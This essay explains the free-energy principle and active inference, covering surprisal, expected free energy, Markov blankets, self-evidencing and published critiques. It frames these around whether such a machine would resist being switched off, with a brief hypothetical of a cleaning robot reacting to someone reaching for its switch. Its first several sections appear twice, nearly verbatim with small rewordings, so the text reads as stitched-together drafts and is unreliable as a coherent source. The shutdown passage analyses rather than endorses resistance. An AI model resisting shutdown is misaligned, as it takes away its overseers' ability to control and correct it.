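# Self-evidencing and the drive to persist: what the free-energy principle implies about self-preservation and shutdown

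## The free-energy principle and active inference in brief

According to the free-energy principle, a theory that began in neuroscience, anything that persists acts so as to stay in its usual states. Would a machine built on that theory resist being switched off?

The free-energy principle describes a living thing as if it carried a statistical model of its surroundings and kept its sensations close to what the model predicts. An animal whose model puts high probability on a body temperature near 37 °C will look for shade when it overheats. Active inference is the accompanying account of behaviour, and also an engineering method that uses the same mathematics. In both, perception and action serve to reduce one quantity, free energy.

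Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free-energy principle around twenty years ago as an account of how brains process information; early papers date from 2005 and 2009. He later extended it to living things, in a 2013 article called "Life as we know it", and then to any system that keeps its structure over time. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) brought together work on a version for agents that choose among a finite set of actions in discrete time steps, and engineers began to write software agents with it. *EcoNet* (2025) uses the method to plan and control household energy resources, and *Normative active inference* (2025) uses it in a numerical proof of principle for AI governance. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (March 2026), de Vries recommended it for robots that must work with fluctuating power and late or missing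 data, but conceded that the engineering case is still "largely unvalidated". Small experiments support most of the advantages he claims, but nobody has stress-tested them in large real-time deployments. The machine in the opening question is therefore, for now, mostly a research prototype.

### Surprisal and free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and observations, which a system uses to infer the causes from the observations. For example, the hidden cause might be whether a body is warm or cold, and the observation whether it shivers. Three numbers then fully specify the model: a prior probability of 0.8 that the body is warm, a probability of 0.1 that it shivers if warm, and a probability of 0.7 that it shivers if cold.

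Now the body shivers. Under the model, it could be warm and shivering, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or cold and shivering, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The sum, 0.22, is the model evidence, which is the probability of the observation under the model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, −ln 0.22 = 1.51 nats (nats are the units for natural logarithms, as bits are for base 2). Had the body not shivered, the evidence would have been 0.78 and the surprisal only 0.25. Lower surprisal means that the observation was more probable under the model; the term does not refer to a feeling of surprise. Maximising the logarithm of the evidence is the same as minimising surprisal.

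Bayes' rule then gives the updated probabilities, or posterior: 0.08/0.22 = 0.36 for warm and 0.64 for cold. This was easy because the evidence was a sum of two terms. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Variational free energy is a way round that sum. Take any guess *q* about the hidden cause *s*, given the observation *o*, and compute

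$$F[q]=\sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}\;=\;-\ln p(o)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\,\big]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so free energy is never smaller than surprisal and equals it when inference is exact. The first expression contains only the guess and the model, so a computer can evaluate it for suitably simple guesses without knowing the evidence.

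With a fifty-fifty guess about the shivering body, free energy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.14) = 1.55. With the exact posterior it falls to 1.51, which equals the surprisal. Ignoring the shiver and keeping the original 0.8 gives 1.91. An algorithm that keeps adjusting *q* to lower *F* therefore moves towards the exact posterior. In this literature *q* is called a "belief", which means only a probability distribution. The term "free energy" is also borrowed, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) warn in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that it is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, although the formulas look alike.

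Changing beliefs cannot bring free energy below 1.51, because that is the surprisal of the observation already made. To lower it further, the body has to stop shivering, for example by putting on a coat, and the surprisal of the new observation is then 0.25. Perception lowers free energy to the surprisal, while action can lower the surprisal itself by changing what there is to observe.

### Markov blankets and characteristic states

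Applying this to a cell or a person requires two more concepts, one for the system's boundary and one for its usual states.

A Markov blanket is the set of states that separates a system from its surroundings, so that the inside and the outside are statistically independent given the blanket's states. Conditions outside a cell are correlated with the chemistry inside it, but only through the cell's surface. Someone who knew the complete state of that surface would learn nothing more about the interior by observing the surroundings. Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. In their picture of a single cell, the membrane supplies the sensory states, and the protein filaments just beneath it, which move the cell, supply the active states. The boundary is statistical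 and need not be a physical surface. De Vries argues that a team of robot footballers could have a collective blanket if its members interact in the right way and the team as a whole has a steady state.

Characteristic states are the states that a given kind of system is usually found in and tends to return to. The steady-state density, a probability distribution over the system's states that does not change with time, makes this idea precise. Friston and colleagues hold that existing over some timescale is the same as having such a density over that timescale.

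A system's characteristic states are the probable ones under its steady-state density, so they have low surprisal. A system that stays in those states therefore keeps its surprisal low, which is the same as keeping model evidence high. This is called self-evidencing, which means behaving in a way that raises the evidence for a model of oneself, here for one's own existence. Friston and colleagues call the principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological", and they consider this a point in its favour.

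### How an active inference agent chooses

Surprisal and variational free energy apply to observations an agent has already made, but to plan, the agent must score observations it has not yet made. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives the clearest account of how it does this.

The agent considers several policies, where a policy is a sequence of future actions (reinforcement learning uses the word differently). For each policy, it uses its generative model to predict which states and observations would follow. It then compares the prediction with its prior preferences, a distribution over the outcomes it expects and therefore acts to bring about. Goals are thus written as expectations. For example, an engineer who wants the agent to avoid shivering gives it a distribution with 0.9 on not shivering and 0.1 on shivering.

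The comparison yields the expected free energy *G* of each policy, and lower is better. In its first standard form it is

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\,H[p(o\mid s)]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here *π* is the policy, *p_C* the preference distribution and *H* the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, so it counts against plans that lead to places where the senses are unreliable. The second form rearranges the same number:

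$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected preference}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\,\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The first term rewards plans whose outcomes the agent prefers, and the second rewards plans whose outcomes would change its beliefs about the hidden state. When the agent must also learn how its world works, a further term, called novelty, rewards plans that would help it learn this.

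A softmax function turns scores into probabilities of acting:

$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{-G(\pi')}}$$

The shivering body illustrates the whole procedure. It has inferred that it is cold with probability 0.64, and its preferences assign 0.9 to not shivering and 0.1 to shivering. It can stay as it is, which leaves the probability of being cold at 0.64, or put on a coat, which would make it warm with probability 0.9.

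| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Information gain | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Put on a coat | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Staying put would be more informative, since it leaves more to find out, but the preference term outweighs this. The agent chooses the coat only two times in three because softmax also gives weaker options some probability. Most implementations add a temperature setting that makes the probabilities more or less even, and multiplying both scores by five would raise the coat's probability to 0.95. Some also add a term for habit.

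If we swap the preferences, so that shivering gets 0.9 and not shivering 0.1, and keep every other number in the model the same, the agent leaves the coat off with probability 0.69. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the preferred outcome is good for the body.

The effect of the information term is easiest to see in the T-maze, a standard test that van Oostrum and colleagues use as their example. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, with equal probability as far as the agent knows, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it enters. A third location holds a cue that shows which arm has the reward. On preferences alone, visiting the cue is worth no more than waiting in the centre, because neither place offers a reward. But the visit would take the agent's belief about the reward's location from 0.5 to certainty, a gain of 0.69 nats, which counts in the policy's favour when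 it is scored. The agent carries out only the first action of the policy it has drawn and then plans again, so it can use what it learned from the cue.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that expected free energy, *G*, is not strictly the variational free energy that an agent expects to register in future, though it is commonly read that way and the name suggests it. Friston and colleagues add that, unlike variational free energy, *G* is not a bound on surprisal. *Active inference* (2019) argues by contradiction that an agent should minimise *G*. An agent that did not expect itself to choose policies with low *G* would infer and pursue other policies, and then it would not be an active inference agent. This argument establishes what counts as an active inference agent, but I doubt anyone outside the field would take it as a reason to build agents this way.

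## The free-energy principle and active inference in brief

According to the free-energy principle, a theory that began in neuroscience, anything that persists acts to stay in its usual states. Would a machine built on that theory refuse to let anyone switch it off?

The free-energy principle describes a living thing as if it carried a statistical model of its surroundings and kept its sensations close to what the model predicts. An animal whose model puts high probability on a body temperature near 37 °C will look for shade when it overheats. Active inference is the accompanying account of behaviour, and also an engineering method that uses the same mathematics. In both, perception and action serve to reduce one quantity, free energy.

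Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed the free-energy principle around twenty years ago as an account of how brains process information; early papers date from 2005 and 2009. He later extended it to living things, in "Life as we know it" (2013), and then to any system that keeps its structure over time. Meanwhile, researchers developed a version for agents that choose among a finite set of actions in discrete time steps, which *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) drew together, and engineers began to write software agents with it. *EcoNet* (2025) applies the method to planning and controlling household energy resources, and *Normative active inference* (2025) uses it in a numerical proof of principle for AI governance. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (March 2026), de Vries recommended it for robots that must work with fluctuating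 power and late or missing data, but conceded that the engineering case is still "largely unvalidated". Small experiments support most of the advantages he claims, but nobody has stress-tested them in large real-time deployments, so the machine in the opening question is still mostly a research prototype.

### Surprisal and free energy

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and observations, which a system uses to infer the causes from the observations. In a simple example, the hidden cause is whether a body is warm or cold, and the observation is whether it shivers. Three numbers specify the whole model: a prior probability of 0.8 that the body is warm, a probability of 0.1 that it shivers if it is warm, and a probability of 0.7 that it shivers if it is cold.

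Now the body shivers. Under the model, it could be warm and shivering, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or cold and shivering, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The total, 0.22, is the model evidence, which is the probability of the observation under the model. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the evidence, −ln 0.22 = 1.51 nats (nats are the units for natural logarithms, as bits are for base 2). If the body had not shivered, the evidence would have been 0.78 and the surprisal only 0.25. A low surprisal means that the observation was probable under the model, and does not measure anyone's feeling of surprise. Minimising surprisal is the same as maximising the logarithm of the evidence.

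Bayes' rule then gives the updated probabilities, or posterior: 0.08/0.22 = 0.36 for warm and 0.64 for cold. This was easy because the evidence was a sum of two terms. De Vries gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Variational free energy is a way round that sum. Take any guess *q* about the hidden cause *s*, given the observation *o*, and compute

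$$F[q]=\sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}\;=\;-\ln p(o)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\,\big]$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Free energy is therefore never smaller than surprisal and equals it when inference is exact. The first expression contains only the guess and the model, so for suitably simple guesses a computer can evaluate it without knowing the evidence.

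With a fifty-fifty guess about the shivering body, free energy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.14) = 1.55. With the exact posterior it falls to 1.51, the surprisal. Ignoring the shiver and keeping the original 0.8 gives 1.91. An algorithm that keeps adjusting *q* to lower *F* thus moves towards Bayes' answer. This literature calls *q* a "belief", meaning only a probability distribution. The term "free energy" is borrowed, and Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, warn that it is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, although the formulas look alike.

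Perception, which changes only beliefs, can lower free energy no further than 1.51, the surprisal of the shivering already observed. Action can lower the surprisal itself by changing what there is to observe. If the body puts on a coat and stops shivering, for example, the surprisal of the new observation is 0.25.

### Markov blankets and characteristic states

Applying this to a cell or a person also requires defining where the system ends and what its usual states are.

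A Markov blanket is the set of states that separates a system from its surroundings, so that the inside and the outside are statistically independent given those states. For example, conditions outside a cell are correlated with the chemistry inside it, but only by way of the cell's surface. Someone who knew the complete state of that surface would learn nothing more about the interior by examining the surroundings. Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. In their picture of a single cell, the membrane supplies the sensory states, and protein filaments just beneath it supply the active ones. The boundary is statistical and need not be a physical surface. De Vries argues that a team of robot footballers could have a collective blanket, provided that its members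 interact in the right way and the team as a whole has a steady state.

Characteristic states are the states that a given kind of system usually occupies and tends to return to. The steady-state density expresses this idea precisely, as a probability distribution over the system's states that does not change with time. According to Friston and colleagues, if a thing exists over some timescale, its density stays the same over that timescale.

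A system's characteristic states are the probable ones under its steady-state density, so they have low surprisal. A system that stays in these states therefore keeps its surprisal low, and if one reads the steady-state density as a model, low surprisal is high evidence for that model. This is why the behavior is called self-evidencing, which means behaving in a way that raises the evidence for a model of oneself, here for one's own existence. The principle follows almost directly from these definitions, and Friston and colleagues themselves call it "so simple that it is (almost) tautological".

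### How an active inference agent chooses

Surprisal and variational free energy apply to observations an agent has already made, but to plan, the agent must also score observations it has not yet made. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) gives the clearest account of how it does this.

The agent considers several policies, which here are sequences of future actions (reinforcement learning uses the word differently). It uses its generative model to predict which states and observations would follow from each policy. It then compares each prediction with its prior preferences, the distribution over outcomes that it expects and therefore acts to bring about. An engineer who wants the agent not to shiver writes that goal as an expectation, for example by assigning a probability of 0.9 to not shivering and 0.1 to shivering.

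The comparison yields the expected free energy *G* of each policy, and lower is better. In its first standard form it is

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\,H[p(o\mid s)]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here *π* is the policy, *p_C* the preference distribution and *H* the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state, so it counts against plans that lead to places where the senses are unreliable. The second form rearranges the same number:

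$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected preference}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\,\big]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

The first term favours plans whose outcomes the agent prefers, and the second favours plans whose outcomes would change its beliefs about the hidden state. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) also includes a novelty term for cases where the agent must learn how its world works. This term favours plans that would help it learn.

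A softmax function turns scores into probabilities of acting:

$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}e^{-G(\pi')}}$$

In the shivering example, the body has inferred that it is probably cold (0.64), and it prefers not to shiver (0.9 against 0.1). It can do nothing, which leaves the probability of being cold at 0.64, or put on a coat, which would make it warm with probability 0.9.

| Policy | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Information gain | Probability of choosing it |
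|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Put on a coat | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Staying put would be more informative, since it leaves more to find out, but the preference term outweighs this. The coat's probability is only about two in three because softmax gives weaker options some probability too. Many implementations add a temperature setting that makes the choice more or less random. For example, multiplying both scores by five would raise the coat's probability to 0.95. Some implementations also add a term for habit.

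If we swap the preferences, so that shivering gets 0.9 and not shivering 0.1, and leave every other number alone, the agent keeps the coat off with probability 0.69. The formula works equally well whether the preferred outcome is good or bad for the body.

The effect of the information term is easiest to see in the T-maze, a standard test that van Oostrum and colleagues use as their example. A reward lies in the left or the right arm, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave. Another location holds a cue that shows which arm contains the reward. On preferences alone, visiting the cue is no better than waiting in the centre, because neither place offers a reward. But the visit would take the agent's belief about the reward's location from 0.5 to certainty, and this gain of 0.69 nats counts in the visit's favour. The agent carries out only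 the first action of the policy it has drawn and then plans again, so it can use what it learned from the cue.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) notes that expected free energy (*G*) is not strictly the variational free energy that an agent expects to register in future, although it is commonly read that way. Friston and colleagues add that, unlike variational free energy, *G* is not a bound on surprisal. *Active inference* (2019) argues by contradiction that an agent should minimise *G*: an agent that did not expect itself to choose policies with low *G* would infer and pursue other policies, and so would not be an active inference agent. This clarifies what counts as an active inference agent, but it gives no reason to think that persisting things in general choose policies this way. The fuller derivations need assumptions beyond persistence. Friston and colleagues obtain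 *G* for what they call precise particles, systems whose own states undergo almost no random fluctuation. De Vries obtains it by adding terms to the generative model that favour informative plans.

### The principle and the method

The free-energy principle is a claim about every system that persists. Many theories in biology address what things must do in order to exist, whereas Friston and colleagues ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare their answer to the principle of least action in physics, which gives no instructions for throwing a ball. As mathematics, the free-energy principle cannot be falsified, but it produces a testable theory once someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular creature. Friston told Lu (2024), in *Bayesian brain computing and the free-energy principle*, that one can describe any entity with persistent characteristics as self-evidencing.

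De Vries lists the principle's conditions as a certain kind of noisy dynamics, a steady state and a Markov blanket. Even when all of them hold, he notes, the dynamics do not require interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs about the world. This is why, in his summary of the principle, systems behave "as if" they minimised free energy.

Active inference as a method is a way to build a particular agent. The designer specifies a generative model, a preference distribution and a list of policies, and a program computes *F* and *G* and acts on the result. The agent's beliefs are numbers in a computer's memory, so they need no interpreting. An engineer can derive this method from probability theory alone, without accepting the free-energy principle's claim about all persisting systems.

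The principle and the method differ most clearly in where preferences come from. Under the principle, saying that a system "expects" a state describes how often the system is in that state. The steady-state density serves as the generative model, so what a system prefers is just what it typically does. Under the method, van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the agent receives its preference distribution from outside, and they keep that distribution separate from the generative model. De Vries gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer specifies the future states that belong to its task.

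Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, takes the preferred outcomes to model the states that a homeostatic system must remain within to persist, but grants that in computational models they work much like an ad hoc reward function. He also points out that a separate preference distribution is not essential, since some formulations use a single model for both prediction and preference. An agent built this way prefers whatever its model treats as typical. This narrows the gap between principle and method but does not close it, because an engineered agent still gets its model from a designer or from training data.

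A robot that runs active inference therefore fits two descriptions. As a physical object that lasts, it has a steady-state density if the conditions hold, whatever software it runs. It also has a model in memory, which its engineers gave it. The formulas above don't require this model to match the physical object's density. A cleaning robot might last ten years with only clean floors in its preference distribution. If someone reached for its switch, its program would use that distribution to choose a response, and would not use any record of those ten years.

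## What self-evidencing means and how it is derived

A cleaning robot that lasts ten years counts as self-evidencing because it lasts, whatever its software does. This use is surprising because the word originally referred to a certain kind of explanation.

### From explanations to brains to everything that persists

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is a key part of the evidence for it. For example, astronomers explain the reddening of a distant galaxy's light by saying that the galaxy is moving away, and their main reason for thinking so is the reddening. This apparent circularity is harmless as long as nobody also uses the galaxy's motion to prove that the light is reddened. Hempel applied the term to explanations, which people put forward and which may turn out to be false.

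Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher of cognitive science, applied the idea to brains in "The Self-Evidencing Brain" (2016). He started from the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce its prediction errors. Suppose a person hears scratching at the door and their brain settles on the hypothesis that a cat is outside. The hypothesis explains the scratching, which is in turn evidence for the hypothesis. Here the explanation is a model in the brain, which the person may be unable to put into words. The brain can also get more evidence through action, such as opening the door. Hohwy concluded that because sensory input is all the evidence a brain ever gets, there is a boundary between brain and world, and the mind is more secluded behind it than many philosophers now think.

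Friston extended the term "self-evidencing" from brains to every persisting thing. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Friston, Da Costa and Parr write, as an informal description, that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". Friston and colleagues call this description "somewhat poetic" in their 2022 exposition. The extension changes the idea more than Hohwy's step did, because the system no longer needs a brain or anything else that forms hypotheses. The evidence now supports the system's own existence, and a probability distribution replaces the hypothesis. We need the derivation to judge whether "evidence" is still the right word.

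### Why a steady state implies a climb

The derivation starts from a system whose state *x* changes for two reasons. One is a regular flow *f*(*x*), which depends only on the present state, and the other is random fluctuation of strength Γ (with a variance of 2Γ per unit of time). Imagine a very large number of copies of the system. The flow moves them about and the fluctuations spread them out. If the system has a steady state, the copies eventually settle into a density *p*(*x*) that stops changing, although each copy keeps moving. When *x* is a single number, this can happen only if the flow carries copies past every point exactly as fast as the fluctuations carry them back:

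$$f(x)\,p(x)=\Gamma\,\frac{dp}{dx}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad f(x)=\Gamma\,\frac{d\ln p(x)}{dx}$$

The flow thus points towards states with a higher log density, and it is stronger where the log density is steeper. When the state has several components, the flow gains a second part:

$$f(x)=\Gamma\,\nabla\ln p(x)\;-\;Q\,\nabla\ln p(x)$$

Here *Q* is an antisymmetric matrix, and both *Q* and Γ are constant for simplicity. The *Q* part, called solenoidal flow, moves the system along contours of equal probability, so it does not change the log density. Friston and colleagues associate it with rhythms such as breathing.

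So far this is ordinary statistical physics. If we treat the steady-state density as a model and the system's present state as an observation, then ln *p* is the log evidence, and the flow increases it. Friston and colleagues assume that whatever persists has such a density, and they interpret this increase as the system seeking evidence for its own existence.

For example, if a body temperature *x* drifts back to 37 °C at a rate of 1 per hour, the flow is −(*x* − 37) degrees per hour. With a noise strength of 0.25, the long-run density is a bell curve around 37 with variance 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Its logarithm is −2(*x* − 37)² plus a constant, so the surprisal is 2 nats higher at 38 degrees than at 37. The slope of the log density at 38 degrees is −4 per degree. Multiplying it by the noise strength gives 0.25 × −4 = −1, which equals the drift at that temperature.

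| Temperature (°C) | Excess surprisal (nats) | Slope of log density | Noise strength × slope | Drift (degrees per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 38 | 2 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| 39 | 8 | −8 | −2 | −2 |

On average, though, the log density doesn't change. In this example, the drift, which is the only part of the motion that "seeking evidence" describes, raises it by an average of 1 nat per hour, and the fluctuations lower it by the same amount. If the two didn't cancel, the density would still be changing and there would be no steady state.

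### The same equation for a cup of tea

A cup of tea that has sat on a table long enough to reach room temperature fluctuates around 20 °C. If we keep the same return rate and noise strength, the only change to the equation is 20 in place of 37. At 21 °C the tea has an excess surprisal of 2 nats and drifts back at 1 degree per hour, so by the same reasoning it is seeking evidence for its existence. Real tea would fluctuate much less and return at a different rate, but the same equation would apply with different numbers.

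The body burns food to stay at 37 degrees, whereas the tea is in equilibrium with the room and needs no fuel to stay there. Friston and colleagues concentrate on systems away from equilibrium, like the body. But in their mathematics this physical difference appears as solenoidal flow, which moves a system along contours of equal probability and so does not increase its evidence. The "evidence-seeking" part of the flow has the same form in both cases. Friston and colleagues note that, up to this point, the formalism applies to steady states of both high and low entropy. They narrow it to low-entropy steady states, in which a system keeps to relatively few of its possible states, only when they turn to organisms.

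The "model" in this argument is the system's own long-run distribution. Someone could estimate it by taking a person's temperature every hour for a year and drawing a histogram. The histogram would give the observer a model of the body, but the body itself need not have one. Mammals regulate their temperature through nerve cells in the brain, which may well represent a target in some form, but the derivation doesn't depend on those cells and applies equally to a cup of tea.

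The comparison with Hempel is also weakest here. Other observations could have shown that the galaxy was not receding. A long-run density cannot be wrong about its system in this way, because it only describes what the system does. If the body had settled around 38 degrees instead, the density would have peaked at 38, and the flow would have climbed that density in the same way.

An engineer can run the argument in reverse by first writing down a density and then building a system whose flow climbs it. Friston and colleagues find this more interesting in practice, since the theory alone is "just a theoretical exercise". The model is then a specification that exists before the system, and the system can fail to match it.

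### Which systems meet the assumptions

The argument so far does not distinguish the inside of a system from the outside. In his full argument, Friston adds a Markov blanket to separate the two, then claims that the inside carries beliefs about the outside. Critics have focused on this part.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined Friston's 2013 argument and found that he and his colleagues had used two definitions of a blanket. One requires that the inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket. The other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other, although Friston had claimed in a 2019 monograph that the first implies the second. One of their counterexamples has four variables (external,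 sensory, active and internal). The external and internal variables do not directly influence each other, but in the steady state they still have a correlation of about 0.15 after controlling for the blanket variables.

The present state of a blanket doesn't record its past. A change in a sensor an hour ago may have affected both the inside and the outside, and both can carry traces of it after the sensor has returned to normal.

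Friston and colleagues, in their reply, accept that the two definitions are not equivalent in general. They say that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and that early formulations failed to make this explicit. They then give conditions on the flow that guarantee a blanket. The solenoidal terms that link the external and sensory states to the active and internal ones must vanish. The counterexamples violate these conditions, so they fall outside the principle. This is a fair answer mathematically, but it replaces a claim about everything that persists with a claim about persisting things that meet a further condition, so it matters how many systems meet it.

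Biehl and colleagues found that in the strictest version of the condition, the four kinds of state form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal. Sensory states then have no direct effect on internal states, and active states have none on external states, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" questionable. Friston and colleagues reply that such chains may be very common. In a cell, for example, the membrane lies between the environment and the filaments that move the cell. Friston and colleagues also have a more general form of the condition that permits the direct effects.

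Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the assumptions in the simplest systems that could satisfy them, linear equations with noise and weak interactions. The statistical blanket held approximately when interactions were very weak. With one variable of each kind and every interaction strength set to 0.1 (relative to a return rate of 1), their formula gives a leftover correlation of only about 0.005 between inside and outside. This correlation grows with the square of the interaction strength, so the approximation soon gets worse as interactions strengthen.

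The solenoidal condition caused more trouble, because its strict version requires each link in the chain to be equally strong in both directions. Sunlight warms a lizard's skin, but the lizard's skin has no comparable effect on the sun. Living things depend on such lopsided interactions, for instance to take in energy and matter, so Aguilera and colleagues concluded that living systems very rarely meet the strict condition. They expected similar problems with the more general form and thought it unlikely that assumptions that fail in such simple systems would hold in more complicated ones.

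Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that these derivations are largely correct but do not refute the principle. He accepted that the version formulated in terms of states is unsuited to certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version formulated in terms of paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

### From states to paths

A path is the whole course of a system over some period, such as an hourly temperature chart. The path-based version asks how probable a path is, given where it started. The negative logarithm of that probability is called the action, and it plays the part that surprisal plays for single states. Leaving out a term that is the same for every path in the temperature example, the action is

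$$\mathcal{A}=\int \frac{\big(\dot x-f(x)\big)^2}{4\Gamma}\,dt$$

where *ẋ* is the rate at which the state actually changes. The most likely path is the one that follows the flow exactly, as if there were no fluctuations. For a body at 38 degrees, this path reaches 37.37 degrees after one hour and 37.05 after three. A path that stays at 38 for the whole first hour has an action of 1 nat, so it is less probable by a factor of about 2.7.

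None of this requires a steady state. The blanket is also easier to obtain. Friston and colleagues show that the statistical independence of inside and outside now follows from the pattern of influences alone. Once we know the blanket's whole history and the starting states, the only uncertainty left on each side comes from its own random fluctuations, which are independent of those on the other side. This removes the problem in the four-variable counterexample, where the blanket's present state did not include its past.

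Friston's collaborators have largely moved to this version. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations when he started working on it. He now considers a blanket over paths the proper way to define a boundary. He connects the two versions through what he calls the sparse coupling conjecture, under which a blanket over paths also gives a blanket over states if the system is sufficiently large and nonlinear. Mathematicians have proved parts of this, and Da Costa says it always holds for certain systems with smooth fluctuations. The conjecture contradicts Aguilera and colleagues' expectation that complicated systems will do worse than simple ones. Because the proofs are only partial, I don't think either side has settled the general case.

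The path-based version covers more systems, but it also changes what "existence" means. Freshly poured tea at 80 degrees, with the same return rate and noise strength as before, is in a state with an excess surprisal of 7,200 nats under the long-run density. In the path-based version, cooling smoothly is the most probable path from that temperature. The tea heads for room temperature in both descriptions, but only the long-run density gives it a set of usual states to return to.

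Friston and colleagues take the independence of paths as necessary and sufficient for something to exist, meaning that it can be distinguished from everything else. A thing can satisfy this for a short time while it changes beyond recognition. Relaxing the steady-state assumption is useful if living things never quite have steady states, but it weakens the connection between self-evidencing and staying the same kind of thing. That connection made "evidence for its own existence" sound like a statement about survival.

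### Whether the inside tracks the outside

The second group of objections concerns beliefs. For every state of the blanket, there is an average state of the inside and a probability distribution over states of the outside, so one can treat the average internal state as standing for that distribution. Suppose that whenever a lizard's skin is at 30 degrees, its internal chemistry has a certain average state and the surrounding air has a certain range of temperatures. The average chemistry then "encodes" a belief about the air. When the skin warms up, the average chemistry and the range of air temperatures change together, which looks like someone revising a belief in light of new data. Friston and colleagues point out that the labels "inside" and "outside" can be swapped, so the same argument also implies that the air tracks the lizard.

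In the 2013 version, Friston made the stronger claim that the internal states themselves encode a distribution over external states, that the flow descends the corresponding free energy, and that these states therefore appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference. Biehl and colleagues found systems for which no such distribution exists, and found that where one does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. The 2013 argument requires only that the gap between free energy and surprisal, which measures how wrong the belief is, has zero slope as the internal and active states change. The gap can therefore be 5 nats or 500, and the system will move exactly as it would if the gap were zero.

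Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, an earlier draft of their reply, agree that the gap can be any size but say its size doesn't matter, because adding a constant to the free energy doesn't change its slopes and so doesn't change the motion. They offer two ways to read the motion as inference. If one stipulates that the belief is the correct posterior, inference is exact but nobody can say what form the belief takes. If one chooses a form for the belief, such as a bell curve, inference is approximate and the gap may not even be constant. They say the principle claims only that a system settling into a steady state can always be read as approximating approximate inference, not that it minimises variational free energy.

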